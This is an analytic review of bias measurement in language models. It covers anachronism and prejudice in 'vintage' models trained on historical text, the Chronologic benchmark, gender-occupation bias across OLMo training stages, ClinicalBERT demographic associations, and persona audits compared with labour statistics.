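Modern text can get past a cutoff date if a library catalogue misdates a modern book, or if an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's text with a program that flags anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. An earlier version of the model described Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the released version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Newer transcription software also sometimes inserts modern facts into old text, because the software is itself a modern language model.

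Kocur gives a more detailed account of such an audit. He searched for words such as "hitler" and "gestapo", for publishers' notices, and for years after 1918 in phrases that give a date. Many apparent anachronisms were false alarms. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, a loan agreed in 1908 ran until 1968, and an encyclopaedia's "1989" was a misreading of 1289. He removed 3,733 documents, including duplicates, which made up 2.5% of the text. Known later writing, mostly translations, still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38%, and there may be more that no word list would catch.

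He then tested whether the models reflected the 1918 cutoff by measuring the probability they assigned to certain words. He measured this in bits per byte, where each additional bit means the model assigned the text half the probability for every byte, which is roughly a letter. In the largest model, words from after 1918 scored about 3.1 bits per byte higher than words of the period, while a modern Polish model showed almost no difference. The result was the same for words that had not been used in the filtering, such as "penicillin" and "supermarket". When given a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall to continue, the largest model gave the year as 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

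### Post-training by modern models

A base model trained on old text continues passages but doesn't answer questions, and nobody in 1930 wrote conversations with a chatbot for it to learn from. Ordinary post-training data would bring in modern knowledge and manners. Levine and colleagues therefore proceeded in stages:

1. They made pairs of instructions and answers out of old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, and trained talkie on them.
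2. They had talkie answer a range of newly written prompts, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well the answers followed the instructions, and trained talkie towards the preferred ones.
3. They trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

Modern preferences can enter in the last two stages. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. If the judge also tended to rate answers higher when they suited a reader of 2026, training would have rewarded those answers too. Levine and colleagues concede that this kind of feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and report that a smaller version wrote in listicles after it. They hope to use vintage models as judges in future. They do not report measuring how far the process shifted talkie's output about women or race, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

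The first stage distorts the period in another way. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release and wrote about it in the blog post *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), thinks the etiquette manuals, one of them from 1859, pulled the chatbot back towards the late Victorian era. He asked it a hundred times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. "A model from 1930" is therefore a loose description, because 1930 is only the latest date of the text, and the earlier text covers a century or more.

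### Prejudice in the Polish models

Kocur measured statistical faithfulness directly for one feature of Polish, the spelling of a common word ending. Print before 1918 used both *-cya* and *-cja*, and later print kept only *-cja*. The later spelling made up 33% of these endings in passages set aside from training and 27% in the largest model's output, a difference well within the margin of error. Two modern Polish models used the later spelling more than 95% of the time, even when the prompt presented the text as a 1905 newspaper in the old spelling. When the prompt included four sample passages with only the old spelling, the rate fell to 45% in one modern model and 77% in the other, compared with 3% in Kocur's model. Examples in the prompt therefore moved the modern Polish models part of the way toward the old spelling, whereas GPT-4o's prose had stayed modern whether it was given one example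 or twenty.

Prejudice is harder to count. Kocur first gave the models the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", a stock phrase of the time. The middle-sized model continued with the hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest produced text in the tone of a population study, with invented and contradictory figures. He points out that a prompt naming the topic shows only that the model can be led to produce such writing.

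Kocur therefore ran a second test with 2,577 neutral openings, taken from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model brought up such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4%). He read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If that rate holds for the rest, about 1% of all continuations would be prejudiced against some group, though with so few cases the margin of error spans a factor of seven. He also had five modern language models judge a slightly different set of continuations by the same written criterion, but their rates differed by up to a factor of 6.3, so he relied on his own reading.

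Kocur would leave such output in because Polish print of the period contained much antisemitic, nationalist, colonial and misogynist writing. He argues that a model that reproduces it has learned what it was meant to learn, and that one that suppresses it would be less useful to the historians it was built for. He accepts that the output is also dangerous, and that the danger depends on who sees it and how. Researchers get the model with documentation and a warning, but he advises against offering it to the public as a chatbot without a filter and a clear explanation.

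The argument is sound for research, where a cleaned-up model would misrepresent its sources. But it depends on the model repeating the prejudice of its text at about the original strength, and Kocur's tests do not establish this. For spelling, he compared the model with passages that were not in its training text. A similar comparison for prejudice would need the same hand count on real continuations of the same openings. Without one, a rate of 1% could match, exaggerate, or understate the prejudice in the newspapers.

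### Testing whether a model can speak for a past group

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, built a benchmark for this purpose from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. It has 866 questions, each with a description of the writer whose answer the model should approximate. One question is about how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the description specifies a history published in 1922 by an Indian physician and nationalist. The correct answer is a passage from that book, which credits Indians. One of the wrong answers is a passage from an 1882 colonial commission that credits Macaulay. Both passages are authentic and come from the same hundred-year span, so a model that has learned only a general period voice has no good way to choose between them.

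The researchers scored models in two ways, with very different results. The first method compares the probability a model assigns to the real answer with the probabilities it assigns to the wrong ones. On questions that ask for a passage suited to a given writer, talkie's base model gave the real passage the highest probability in 24.9% of cases, compared with 13.6% for the best modern model without extra training on period text. Modern models can do worse than guessing here because they assign higher probability to answers in modern prose than to authentic ones. The chatbot version of talkie scored about the same as the base model on these passages, but post-training reduced its accuracy on questions of knowledge and inference from 44.0% to 25.1%.

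In the second method, the model writes its own answer, and Claude compares it with real passages and weaker ones. The researchers set the scale so that a genuine period passage averages 90. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, compared with 32.9 for talkie's chatbot and 26.0 for GPT-4o. Based on the researchers' calibration of these scores, a human reader would prefer GPT-5.6's answer to talkie's about seven times in ten.

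The 2025 finding about prompting therefore no longer holds for the newest commercial models, at least for dates. When GPT-6 Astra writes a text for a given year, the dating program usually places it within four years of the target. But a second program, trained to tell real period prose from machine imitations, gave the model's writing only 23.7 out of 100 for authenticity. The researchers inspected the output and found that the modern models exaggerate whatever makes the past look different from the present. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women are excessively pious.

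Caricature of this kind is bias amplification measured against the writing of an earlier period. If half the women in the novels of 1880 were devout and nearly all the women in a model's imitation are, the model has made the period look more uniform than it was. *Chronologic* does not measure this, and the observation about pious women comes from reading the answers. The descriptions of the writers do help. GPT-5.4's score for written passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers gave it mismatched descriptions, so the model was using those details. Reasoning models could also often recognise their own failures, choosing the real answer between 71% and 84% of the time when it was offered alongside their poor ones.

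Only the first of the two methods is relevant to statistical faithfulness. A good written answer shows that a model can produce one suitable passage, perhaps after long reasoning. A historian who wants to know how common an opinion was needs the model's probabilities to match the frequencies in the period's writing, and *Chronologic* concludes that no model it tested is good enough for that.

### The argument over talkie

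Levine and colleagues built talkie mainly to study language models. They want to know how well a model can predict events after its cutoff, whether it can arrive at later inventions, and whether it can learn to program from a few examples when its training text never describes a digital computer. They also point out that nearly all modern models learn from the web, directly or indirectly, which makes it hard to separate facts about language models from facts about the web. The prejudices of the text matter little for most of these purposes. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its sources and can produce offensive output.

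In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack, two doctoral researchers in history and one in computer science, criticise what happened when talkie, a research model, became a public chatbot advertised as "an LM from 1930". When they asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, talkie answered no and recommended separate teaching by race. They also quote an answer calling women intellectually inferior to men. They object that a casual user will take such answers as what people in 1930 believed, when the answers represent the views of a mostly white and male elite who wrote for print. Months before the release, Farr had asked the talkie team how they would choose their sources and acknowledge the gaps, and found them only vaguely interested. The team has not released the training text, so nobody outside can check what it contains.

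The two sides also disagree about correction. The team described safety training against offensive answers as putting a thumb on the scale. Polay and colleagues reply that the choice of sources had already tipped it. They are right that no neutral starting point exists, but safety training would not repair the fault they describe, because it would remove the answer about the Black professor without supplying what Black parents or teachers in 1930 thought. The filter the team added after release has the same weakness, since it only hides some answers behind a warning that they may be inappropriate. The critics propose a warning that the answer is incomplete and at best one narrow perspective, which fits the problem better.

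### Whose period

Polay and colleagues describe how voices can be lost from the record. Much was never printed, much of what was printed has not been scanned, and most scanned handwriting has not been transcribed. Göttlich and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about vintage models, report a similar warning from a speaker at their workshop. The speaker argued that the models condense archives shaped by conquest and wealth and may reproduce those hierarchies. When Breen asked talkie seventy times about its age, profession and home, most of the answers described men, often in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman.

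Collecting more text does not necessarily widen the range of voices. Wieszcz-XIX has over three thousand times as many words as the existing hand-annotated collection of Polish from the period, but 79% of its text comes from the digital library of one university in Kraków, and 94% of its scanned documents are issues of periodicals. Material that the library did not collect or scan is therefore scarce in the model.

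The old spellings show another problem with trying to match a period. Across the collection, 28% of the endings have the later spelling, and the model comes close to that rate. But most newspapers kept to one form. In Lwów, *Gazeta Lwowska* used the later spelling 5% of the time and *Dziennik Polski* 98%. A model that mixes the two spellings at the average rate within one article matches the collection overall but resembles almost none of the newspapers in it. The same may well be true of opinions. If a third of the newspapers opposed votes for women and the rest supported them, a model could match the overall proportion without reflecting the position of any one newspaper.

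*Chronologic* avoids some of this by asking about a particular kind of writer at a particular date, such as an Indian nationalist in 1922, so "faithful" has a definite meaning that can be tested against a real passage. Its makers sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books published in Bombay and Tokyo. Breen suggests post-training on other records, such as the testimony of accused people and witnesses at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, or building characters from wills, parish registers and account books. The court records contain speech by people who published nothing, but clerks wrote it down, and only because someone was on trial.

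Representing the whole population of an earlier period faithfully is a stricter standard. Researchers can test it for occupations because a census counted the women who were teachers or clerks whether or not anyone wrote about them. No comparable count exists for attitudes in 1860 or 1913, since regular opinion polls began only in the 1930s. Researchers could in principle compare the Ranke-4B versions that have the latest training cutoffs with the first of those polls. For earlier dates, the main evidence of what people thought is the writing they left, which is largely the same material the models learned from.

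## OLMo: one bias followed from training text to finished model

Most developers keep their training text private, so outsiders can compare a model's output with labour statistics but not with the text it learned from. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first version, explains that secrecy about training text had made it hard to study how the text affects a model. The first OLMo learned from Dolma, which *Dolma* (2024) describes as three trillion tokens of English from web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopaedias.

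The institute also publishes the base model and the versions produced during post-training, so researchers can see at which stage a bias changes. Two groups have studied gender and occupation this way, one with the first OLMo and one with OLMo 3. Both found that post-training increased the share of women, but the base models leaned in opposite directions.

### The first OLMo

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, chose 220 occupations and collected up to 100,000 Dolma documents mentioning each one. They counted the male and female words, such as "he" or "husband", that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Overall, women were scarcer in the text than in the BLS figures. Rudinger and colleagues' older comparison found the same for web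 news.

The researchers then had three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model write about the same occupations. These were the base model, an "SFT" model trained further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and an "Instruct" model trained after that on preferences between answers. They collected over 3 million texts, using 23 prompts for each occupation, four decoding settings, and 50 responses for each combination of prompt and setting. They counted a text as female if all its gendered words were female and as male if all were male, and discarded the rest.

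On average across occupations, women's share was 8.5 percentage points lower in the base model's output than in the training text. It was 10.5 points higher than in the text for the SFT model and 27.1 points higher for the Instruct model, which over-represented women in most occupations. Most occupations already leaned male in the text, so the base model amplified bias under this report's definition. Thaler and colleagues also conclude that the base model amplifies bias, but their formula gives a positive score to any rise in women's share, so their tables show a negative amplification score for the base model and a large positive one for the Instruct model.

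### The distance-from-parity score

A second measure in the same study gives a different impression. It takes the distance between each occupation's gender shares and an equal split, and averages the distances over all occupations:

d(o) = ½ (|p(women) − 0.5| + |p(men) − 0.5|) = |p(women) − 0.5|

The score is 0 when men and women appear equally often and 0.5 when only one gender appears. It averaged 0.25 for the training text, 0.35 for the base model, 0.21 for the SFT model and 0.25 for the Instruct model. By this measure, the Instruct model is as biased as the training text. But the text leans towards men and the model mostly towards women, which the score doesn't show because the formula takes an absolute value.

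The effect is easier to see in groups of occupations. Thaler and colleagues report the distances in the table below. The percentages are calculated from those distances, and their direction comes from the reported changes in women's share. The two sets of figures agree to within about four points.

| Group of occupations | Training text | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 0.31 (19% women) | 0.38 (12%) | 0.20 (70%) |
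| Management | 0.30 (20%) | 0.35 (15%) | 0.15 (65%) |
| Protective service | 0.29 (21%) | 0.38 (12%) | 0.00 (50%) |
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 (13%) | 0.43 (7%) | 0.23 (27%) |

For architecture and engineering, the share of women rises from 12% in the base model to 70% in the Instruct model. The score nearly halves, but this is not a partial correction, because the output has passed parity and now leans female. In construction, the score falls by about the same amount, but the output moves closer to an equal split and still leans male.

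The group scores can also hide bias in individual occupations. Homemakers, one of four occupations in the cleaning group, are 84.8% women, which puts them 0.348 from parity. Even if the other three were perfectly balanced, the four distances would average 0.087, yet the reported group score is 0.02. The researchers must have combined the occupations before measuring the distance, which lets female-leaning and male-leaning occupations cancel out.

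### Decoding settings and tuning data

Thaler and colleagues tried four decoding settings: drawing words directly from the model's probabilities, lowering the temperature to 0.7, and applying each of two rules that discard unlikely words. For each of the three models, the decoding setting and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share.

The test method partly explains that figure, because a lower temperature pushes male-leaning and female-leaning occupations in opposite directions, and these shifts can cancel in the overall share. The base model leaned male in most occupations, so the shifts should not cancel there, and the result is still reasonable evidence that decoding did not cause that model's wider skew.

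The tuning data may partly explain the later rise in women's share. The example answers used for the SFT model leaned male by 61% to 39%, but were more balanced than Dolma. The preference data consist of accepted and rejected answers to the same questions. Men outnumbered women in both, by an average of 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference pushed the Instruct model towards women.

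Their suggestion could also explain why the model went past parity when neither set of answers did. Preference training makes accepted answers more probable relative to rejected ones, so the model learns from the difference between the two sets and can go past the gender ratio of the accepted answers. Testing this would require training the model again on pairs whose accepted and rejected answers contain the same share of women.

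### OLMo 3

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through four stages: the base model, then versions trained on example answers, on preferences, and on rewards for answers that a program can check. They asked each version for short life stories of people in 15 occupations. The prompt included the occupation and whether the person had attended university, and left details such as name and gender to the model. They collected 9,600 stories across four temperatures.

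Another language model, Flan-T5, then labeled each character as male, female or of unstated gender. The researchers tested it on another 9,600 stories whose prompts had specified the gender, and it labeled 90.5% of them correctly.

The results are given as odds, the number of stories about women divided by the number about men. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after training on rewards. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise women's share of the stories for an occupation from 50% to 76%, but from 1% to only 3%.

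The 95% confidence intervals run from 1.72 to 3.11, from 1.65 to 4.65 and from 2.14 to 4.62. All three are well above 1, so the tuned models clearly produced more women than the base model. But the intervals overlap so much that the steady increase from stage to stage is much less certain.

Temperature had a larger effect than in the earlier study. The reported effect implies that the odds of a female character were roughly two and a half times as high at a temperature of 0.2 as at 1.0, a difference comparable to the effect of post-training. This is expected in a model that already favours female characters, because a low temperature makes the more likely answer even more likely.

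Post-training made female characters more likely across the occupations but did not remove the differences between occupations. In the separate rates for each occupation, the male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have a female character. Compared with artists, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries, 0.23 times as high for engineers and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. These odds ratios cannot show that the order of the occupations persisted, because their statistical model assumes that each training stage multiplies the odds by the same amount in every occupation.

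Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found similar persistence with a different kind of test. They gave models pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one with its opposite, and recorded which sentence each model gave the higher probability. In a small version of OLMo 2, the preference for stereotypes formed mostly within the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards, including in post-training. It tended to be stronger for stereotypes whose words occur together more often in the training text. These tests do not measure how many of the people a model writes about are women, so the results are compatible with a large rise in that share.

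Counting characters also doesn't measure how the model describes them. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the content varied between stories when the prompt specified a gender. The base model's stories about women varied slightly more than its stories about men. After post-training, the stories about women varied less than those about men, by about half a standard deviation, because the stories about men had gained much more variety.

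### What the OLMo 3 tuning data can explain

Gadhia and colleagues searched the 2.1 million example conversations used in the first stage of post-training for a cause of the shift towards female characters. Female words outnumbered male ones by 7.7%, but most mentions of the 15 occupations were male. They conclude that neither imbalance accounts for the shift.

That conclusion rests on only part of the tuning data. To find the gender of the people mentioned, the researchers labelled the users' messages, but this type of training usually teaches a model to reproduce the answers. If the answers contained invented female engineers and doctors, the occupation count would have missed them. The researchers also did not audit the data for the two later stages. The source of the shift therefore remains unknown, and the tuning data could still be responsible.

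### Two base models that lean in opposite directions

The results for the base models are harder to reconcile. The first OLMo's base model wrote about a smaller share of women than its training text did, and that text already underrepresented women compared with the workforce. Gadhia and colleagues tested OLMo 3's base model on 84 occupations before choosing their 15, and for nearly all 84 it produced a larger share of women than in the BLS figures. Nobody has tested why the two models differ, but there are several possible reasons.

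A base model no longer learns only from ordinary text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the main pretraining, the developers trained OLMo 3 on another 100 billion tokens that included instruction data and written-out reasoning, to prepare it for post-training. A final stage, which taught the model to handle long documents, included exercises written by OLMo 2 Instruct, an already finished assistant. OLMo 3 could pick up assistants' habits from such text. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that ten recent models typically wrote about women in 65% to more than 80% of their stories. However, no one has reported how often women appear in the text used in OLMo 3's later training stages.

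The different prompts may be another reason. Thaler and colleagues gave their base model short openings such as "The engineer went to". Gadhia and colleagues asked for a personal story about someone's background, hopes and difficulties, and named gender as a detail to fill in. These prompts may elicit different kinds of writing, with different shares of women. The counting methods also differ, because Flan-T5 could use a character's name to identify gender and Thaler and colleagues' word lists could not.

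Researchers could separate these explanations with fairly little work. They could give both sets of prompts to both base models and to the published copies of OLMo 3 that the institute saved before the later training stages. They would also need to count occupations in OLMo 3's own pretraining text. Gadhia and colleagues compared the model only with labour statistics, so it is still unknown whether the base model amplified, repeated or reversed the bias in that text.

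### Changes in the prompt between stages

A base model does not reliably answer requests, so both groups had to write one set of prompts for it and another for the tuned models. Thaler and colleagues gave their base model sentences to continue, but asked their tuned models to do things such as describe a job candidate. The difference between the base model and the first tuned model therefore combines the effects of training and prompt wording.

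Comparisons between two tuned models avoid the problem because the prompts are the same. In the first OLMo, women's share was 16.6 points higher for the Instruct model than for the SFT model, and prompt wording cannot explain the difference. In OLMo 3, most of the increase came at the step where the prompt changed. The odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 from the first tuned version to the last, and even this rise is uncertain because the intervals are wide. However, Gadhia and colleagues kept their two prompts similar. The main difference was that the base model's prompt ended with the opening words of the story.

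### Counting text and output by different rules

Thaler and colleagues also measured bias differently in Dolma and in the first OLMo's base model, which makes the two harder to compare. In the training text, they counted every gendered word that shared a sentence with the occupation, but they discarded any model response that contained both male and female words. This difference alone could make the model appear to amplify the bias.

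In an invented set of 100 passages about engineers, 20 contain only female words, 50 contain only male words, and 30 contain an equal number of each. If every passage has the same number of gendered words, 35% of those words are female. If the mixed passages are discarded, women account for 20 of the remaining 70 passages, or about 29%. If the training text were counted the first way and the model's output the second, a model that copied the passages perfectly would seem to have lowered women's share by six points, which is not far from the 8.5 points reported for the base model. It is unknown how much of the reported drop came from the counting rules, because that depends on how many mixed sentences and responses there were.

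### Mismatched captions and prompts

Seshadri and colleagues measured the effect of a similar mismatch in their study of Stable Diffusion. For each occupation, they first compared the generated pictures with a random sample of 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones. But the prompts did not mention gender, and among training pictures whose captions also did not mention it, women were about 10% of the engineers, so the amplification disappeared for this occupation.

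This happens because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions specified the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. A prompt that doesn't mention gender, such as "mechanic", therefore corresponds to the pictures whose captions don't mention it either, and these show a higher proportion of men than the full set does.

Across 62 occupations, average amplification fell as the captions and prompts became more alike:

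| Training captions and prompts compared | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample of captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is partly a product of the study's design, since a prompt that says "female mechanic" makes the model draw a woman. When the researchers used only captions without gender words as prompts, amplification was 2.05 points. Most of the original effect therefore came from the comparison, but a small part remained.

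The same thing could happen in text. Writers say "male nurse" more readily than "female nurse", and Thaler and colleagues counted "male" as a male word, so each "male nurse" in Dolma raised men's share of nurses. But a prompt such as "The nurse went to" leaves out the adjective. A model that had learned Dolma perfectly would continue the prompt the way similar sentences in Dolma continue. If writers state gender mainly when it is unexpected, those sentences are more stereotyped than Dolma as a whole. The comparison would then show amplification even if the model had added no bias of its own.

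A fairer test would compare the model's continuations with sentences in Dolma that begin the same way as the prompts, using the same rule to record which gender appears next in each. Researchers could do this for the first OLMo because Dolma is public. Until they do, the base model's wider male skew is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

### Inherited and model-made associations in ClinicalBERT

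In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tried to separate associations that come from the training text from those that arise in the model. ClinicalBERT predicts missing words, and its developers built it by further training BERT, a general language model, on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "White male" into 98 sentences from those notes and measured how each changed the probability of words such as "refused" and "agreed".

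For each statistically significant difference, Soetan checked whether the word was also more or less common in the notes about that group. In 21 of 32 cases (65.6%), including 12 of the 15 about Black patients, the model's difference was the opposite of the one in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.75 times in notes about White patients, but the model assigned the word a lower probability after "Black female" than after "White male".

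Soetan calls these contradictions bias amplification and concludes that the model generated most of its bias itself. In the terms used here they are reversals, because amplification has to go in the same direction as the source. Soetan's method would miss ordinary amplification. If a model doubled a difference found in the notes, Soetan would class the result as a reflection of the text because the direction was the same.

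The evidence that the model created these associations is also weak, for several reasons:

- Soetan took each patient's race from separate hospital records, but the model learned from the notes. Where a note did not mention race, the model had no way to connect its words with a racial group.
- Some associations may come from the general text that BERT learned from before it was trained on hospital notes.
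- The comparison ignores the size of a difference. "Agitated" counts as a contradiction for Black patients, although its rates in the notes are almost equal, at 4.62 for Black patients and 4.38 for White patients.
- The word counts appear to come from very little text. Every rate given for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, which is what a single occurrence in 2,100 words would produce.
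- The paper's tables list only 17 significant results, and it does not explain how these relate to the 32 used for the main figure.

Checking the direction of each association against the source is still a useful first step. It would be more convincing in a model like OLMo, where researchers could search for passages that actually contain the inserted description and compare both the direction and the size of the difference.

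### Experiments that change the training text

All the studies so far in this section compare a finished model with its text. Changing the text and training again is a stronger way to find a cause, and it is practical with small models. In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) trained 243 small models on about 1.5 million sentences from the 2018, 2020 or 2024 version of Wikipedia. They added up to 1,000 stereotyped sentences written by GPT-4o, at most 0.07% of the text, to some of the training sets.

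Of these models, 81 were n-gram models, an older design that predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. A 2-gram model uses one preceding word and a 6-gram model uses five. The other 162 were small transformers, the design behind current language models. The researchers scored each model by the share of sentence pairs in which it gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its opposite, so a model with no preference should score 0.5.

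The added stereotypes hardly affected the n-gram models, whose scores rose by 0.5% to 1%. In a subset of the small transformers, the average score rose from 0.433 with Wikipedia alone to 0.483 with a third of the added sentences and 0.524 with all of them. In somewhat larger transformers, modelled on GPT-2, the average fell from 0.513 to 0.500 and then 0.491, but these differences are smaller than the usual variation between models. Because the two groups of transformers responded differently to the same text, it is risky to apply either result to a model hundreds of times larger.

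The small transformers' rise in score doesn't show that they amplified the stereotypes. The score depends only on which sentence in each pair is more probable, so a tiny change in probability can reverse the result for a pair. A nine-point rise could come from many small changes in proportion to the added text.

Some of the n-gram scores may also be artifacts of the scoring formula. With the simplest method of handling unseen sequences, the 6-gram models scored about 0.26, which more likely reflects ties than a strong preference against stereotypes. If most five-word contexts in the test never occurred in the training text, the model would give every next word the same probability, so two sentences of equal length would often tie. The formula counts a tie as a preference for the non-stereotyped sentence, which lowers the score.

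The year of the training text also affected the scores. Without any added stereotypes, the standard small transformers averaged 0.34 when trained on the 2018 Wikipedia and 0.47 on the 2020 version, a larger difference than the added sentences usually made. Kabir and colleagues also trained identical models on three samples from 2020. The models' scores stayed within about two points of each other, so random variation in which sentences were sampled probably doesn't explain the gap between years.

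Yahia and colleagues found similar evidence in larger, billion-parameter models, which other researchers had trained on 25 different mixtures of text. Leaving Reddit out of one mixture brought the gender score closer to neutral on both of their tests, but it raised the race score on one test and lowered it on the other.

They also compared ten models that had the same design and training text and differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the text. The overall stereotype score varied by 3.9 points across the ten, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. The OLMo studies measure women's share on a different scale, so these ranges do not apply to them directly. But each OLMo study followed a single training run, so neither can show how biased its base model would have been with another seed.

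## Invented workers compared with labour statistics

Auditors study models whose training text is private by asking them to invent workers, counting the workers in each gender or racial group, and comparing each group's share with Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures.

Comparing invented workers with labour statistics shows how far a model's output departs from the workforce, but not whether the model amplified the bias in its training text. If women hold 15% of the jobs in an occupation but are 5% of the workers a model invents, the model may have exaggerated the skew in its training text, copied it or reduced it.

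### GPT-2 and the 2023 pronoun test

An early audit, *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021), had the smallest version of GPT-2 complete "The woman works as a ..." and "The man works as a ..." 7,000 times each, along with versions that added an ethnicity, religion or other description. The audit then compared the jobs the model gave with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2019.

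Within most jobs, GPT-2's gender split was close to the real one but a little less extreme. Its share of women was on average 8.7 points higher than the real share in jobs where women hold less than a quarter of the positions, and 6.5 points lower in jobs where they hold more than three quarters. Kirk and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may write more about exceptional cases, such as male secretaries, which would be another example of reporting bias.

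But GPT-2 also concentrated women in very few jobs. Eight jobs accounted for half of its answers about women, compared with sixteen for men. The five most common (waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher) made up 41% of the answers about women, while the five most common jobs among actual American women employ 17% of them.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that 4% of women and 0.5% of men are nurses, and that a model answers "nurse" for 12% of women and 1.5% of men. With equal numbers of men and women, eight in nine nurses are women in both cases, so the model gets the gender split within nursing right. But it triples the proportion of women who are nurses. An audit that measures only the gender split within each job will miss this kind of bias.

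In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models released that year ambiguous sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", and asked who was late. When the pronoun was "she", the models chose the job stereotyped as female 6.8 times as often as the other job. When it was "he", they chose the job stereotyped as male 3.4 times as often. Only 5% of their answers mentioned the ambiguity. When the researchers resolved it by adding names, such as "John, the nurse", the models chose correctly in 97% to 99% of cases, so they relied on the stereotype mainly when the sentence didn't show who the pronoun referred to.

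Kotek and colleagues also compared the models' choices with the BLS figures and with people's ratings of how male or female each occupation seems. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. For "he", the score was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the BLS figures. For "she", the scores were close, at 0.49 and 0.46.

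They conclude that the models amplify bias beyond both the ratings and the statistics. But always picking the more likely answer can amplify bias by itself, as with the unclear photographs of cooks, and the models gave the same answer on all three attempts about 90% of the time.

### The persona audit

In a much larger audit, *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium an occupation and asked for personas of American workers in it. Each persona included a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. The researchers covered 41 occupations, used the default temperature, and made each request in a separate conversation so that a model could not balance one persona against another. They report more than 1.5 million personas, although the sample sizes they give (10,000 per occupation for three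 of the models and 1,000 for DeepSeek) come to about 1.27 million, which is still ample.

The first measure was each group's share of the personas minus its BLS share. Averaged over occupations and models, the gap was −31 percentage points for White workers, −9 for Black workers, +17 for Hispanic workers and +12 for Asian workers. The nine-point loss for Black workers is proportionally much larger than the 31-point loss for White workers, because Black workers make up a far smaller share of the workforce.

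Part of the White gap probably arises because the BLS records Hispanic ethnicity separately from race. Most Hispanic workers therefore also count as White, and the shares add up to more than 100%. The models gave fewer than 1% of the personas more than one label, so the four average gaps add up to −11 points instead of zero. This overlap might explain about a third of the White shortfall. Van der Linden and colleagues interpret the missing double labels as an erasure of mixed-race people. However, a third of cooks have two labels in the BLS data, more likely because many are both Hispanic and White.

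### Separating a shift from exaggeration

An average gap can hide two different patterns. A model might add women to every occupation equally, or it might exaggerate the differences between occupations. Van der Linden and colleagues separated these with a regression, which fits a line through the 41 occupations. In simplified form, the line is

model share = median + shift + slope × (actual share − median)

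The median is the group's actual share in the middle occupation when all 41 are ranked by that share. The shift, or intercept, is how far the model's share is from the actual share at the median. A slope of 1 means the same shift applies to every occupation, a slope above 1 means the model widens the differences between occupations, and a slope below 1 means it narrows them.

In the following invented example, women hold 36% of the jobs in the median occupation and the model has a shift of +5 points.

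| Actual share of women | Model's share with a slope of 1 | Model's share with a slope of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 17% |
| 36% | 41% | 41% |
| 70% | 75% | 92% |

With a slope of 1.5, the share of women in the first occupation falls, because the stretching subtracts eight points and the overall shift adds only five.

The researchers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve, which stays between 0% and 100%, because a straight line eventually gives impossible results, such as 107% women in an occupation where the actual share is 80%. They then converted the curve's coefficients back into a shift in percentage points and a slope relative to 1.

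| Group | Average gap (points) | Shift at the median occupation (points) | Slope above or below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | +1.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −0.89 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | +0.43 |
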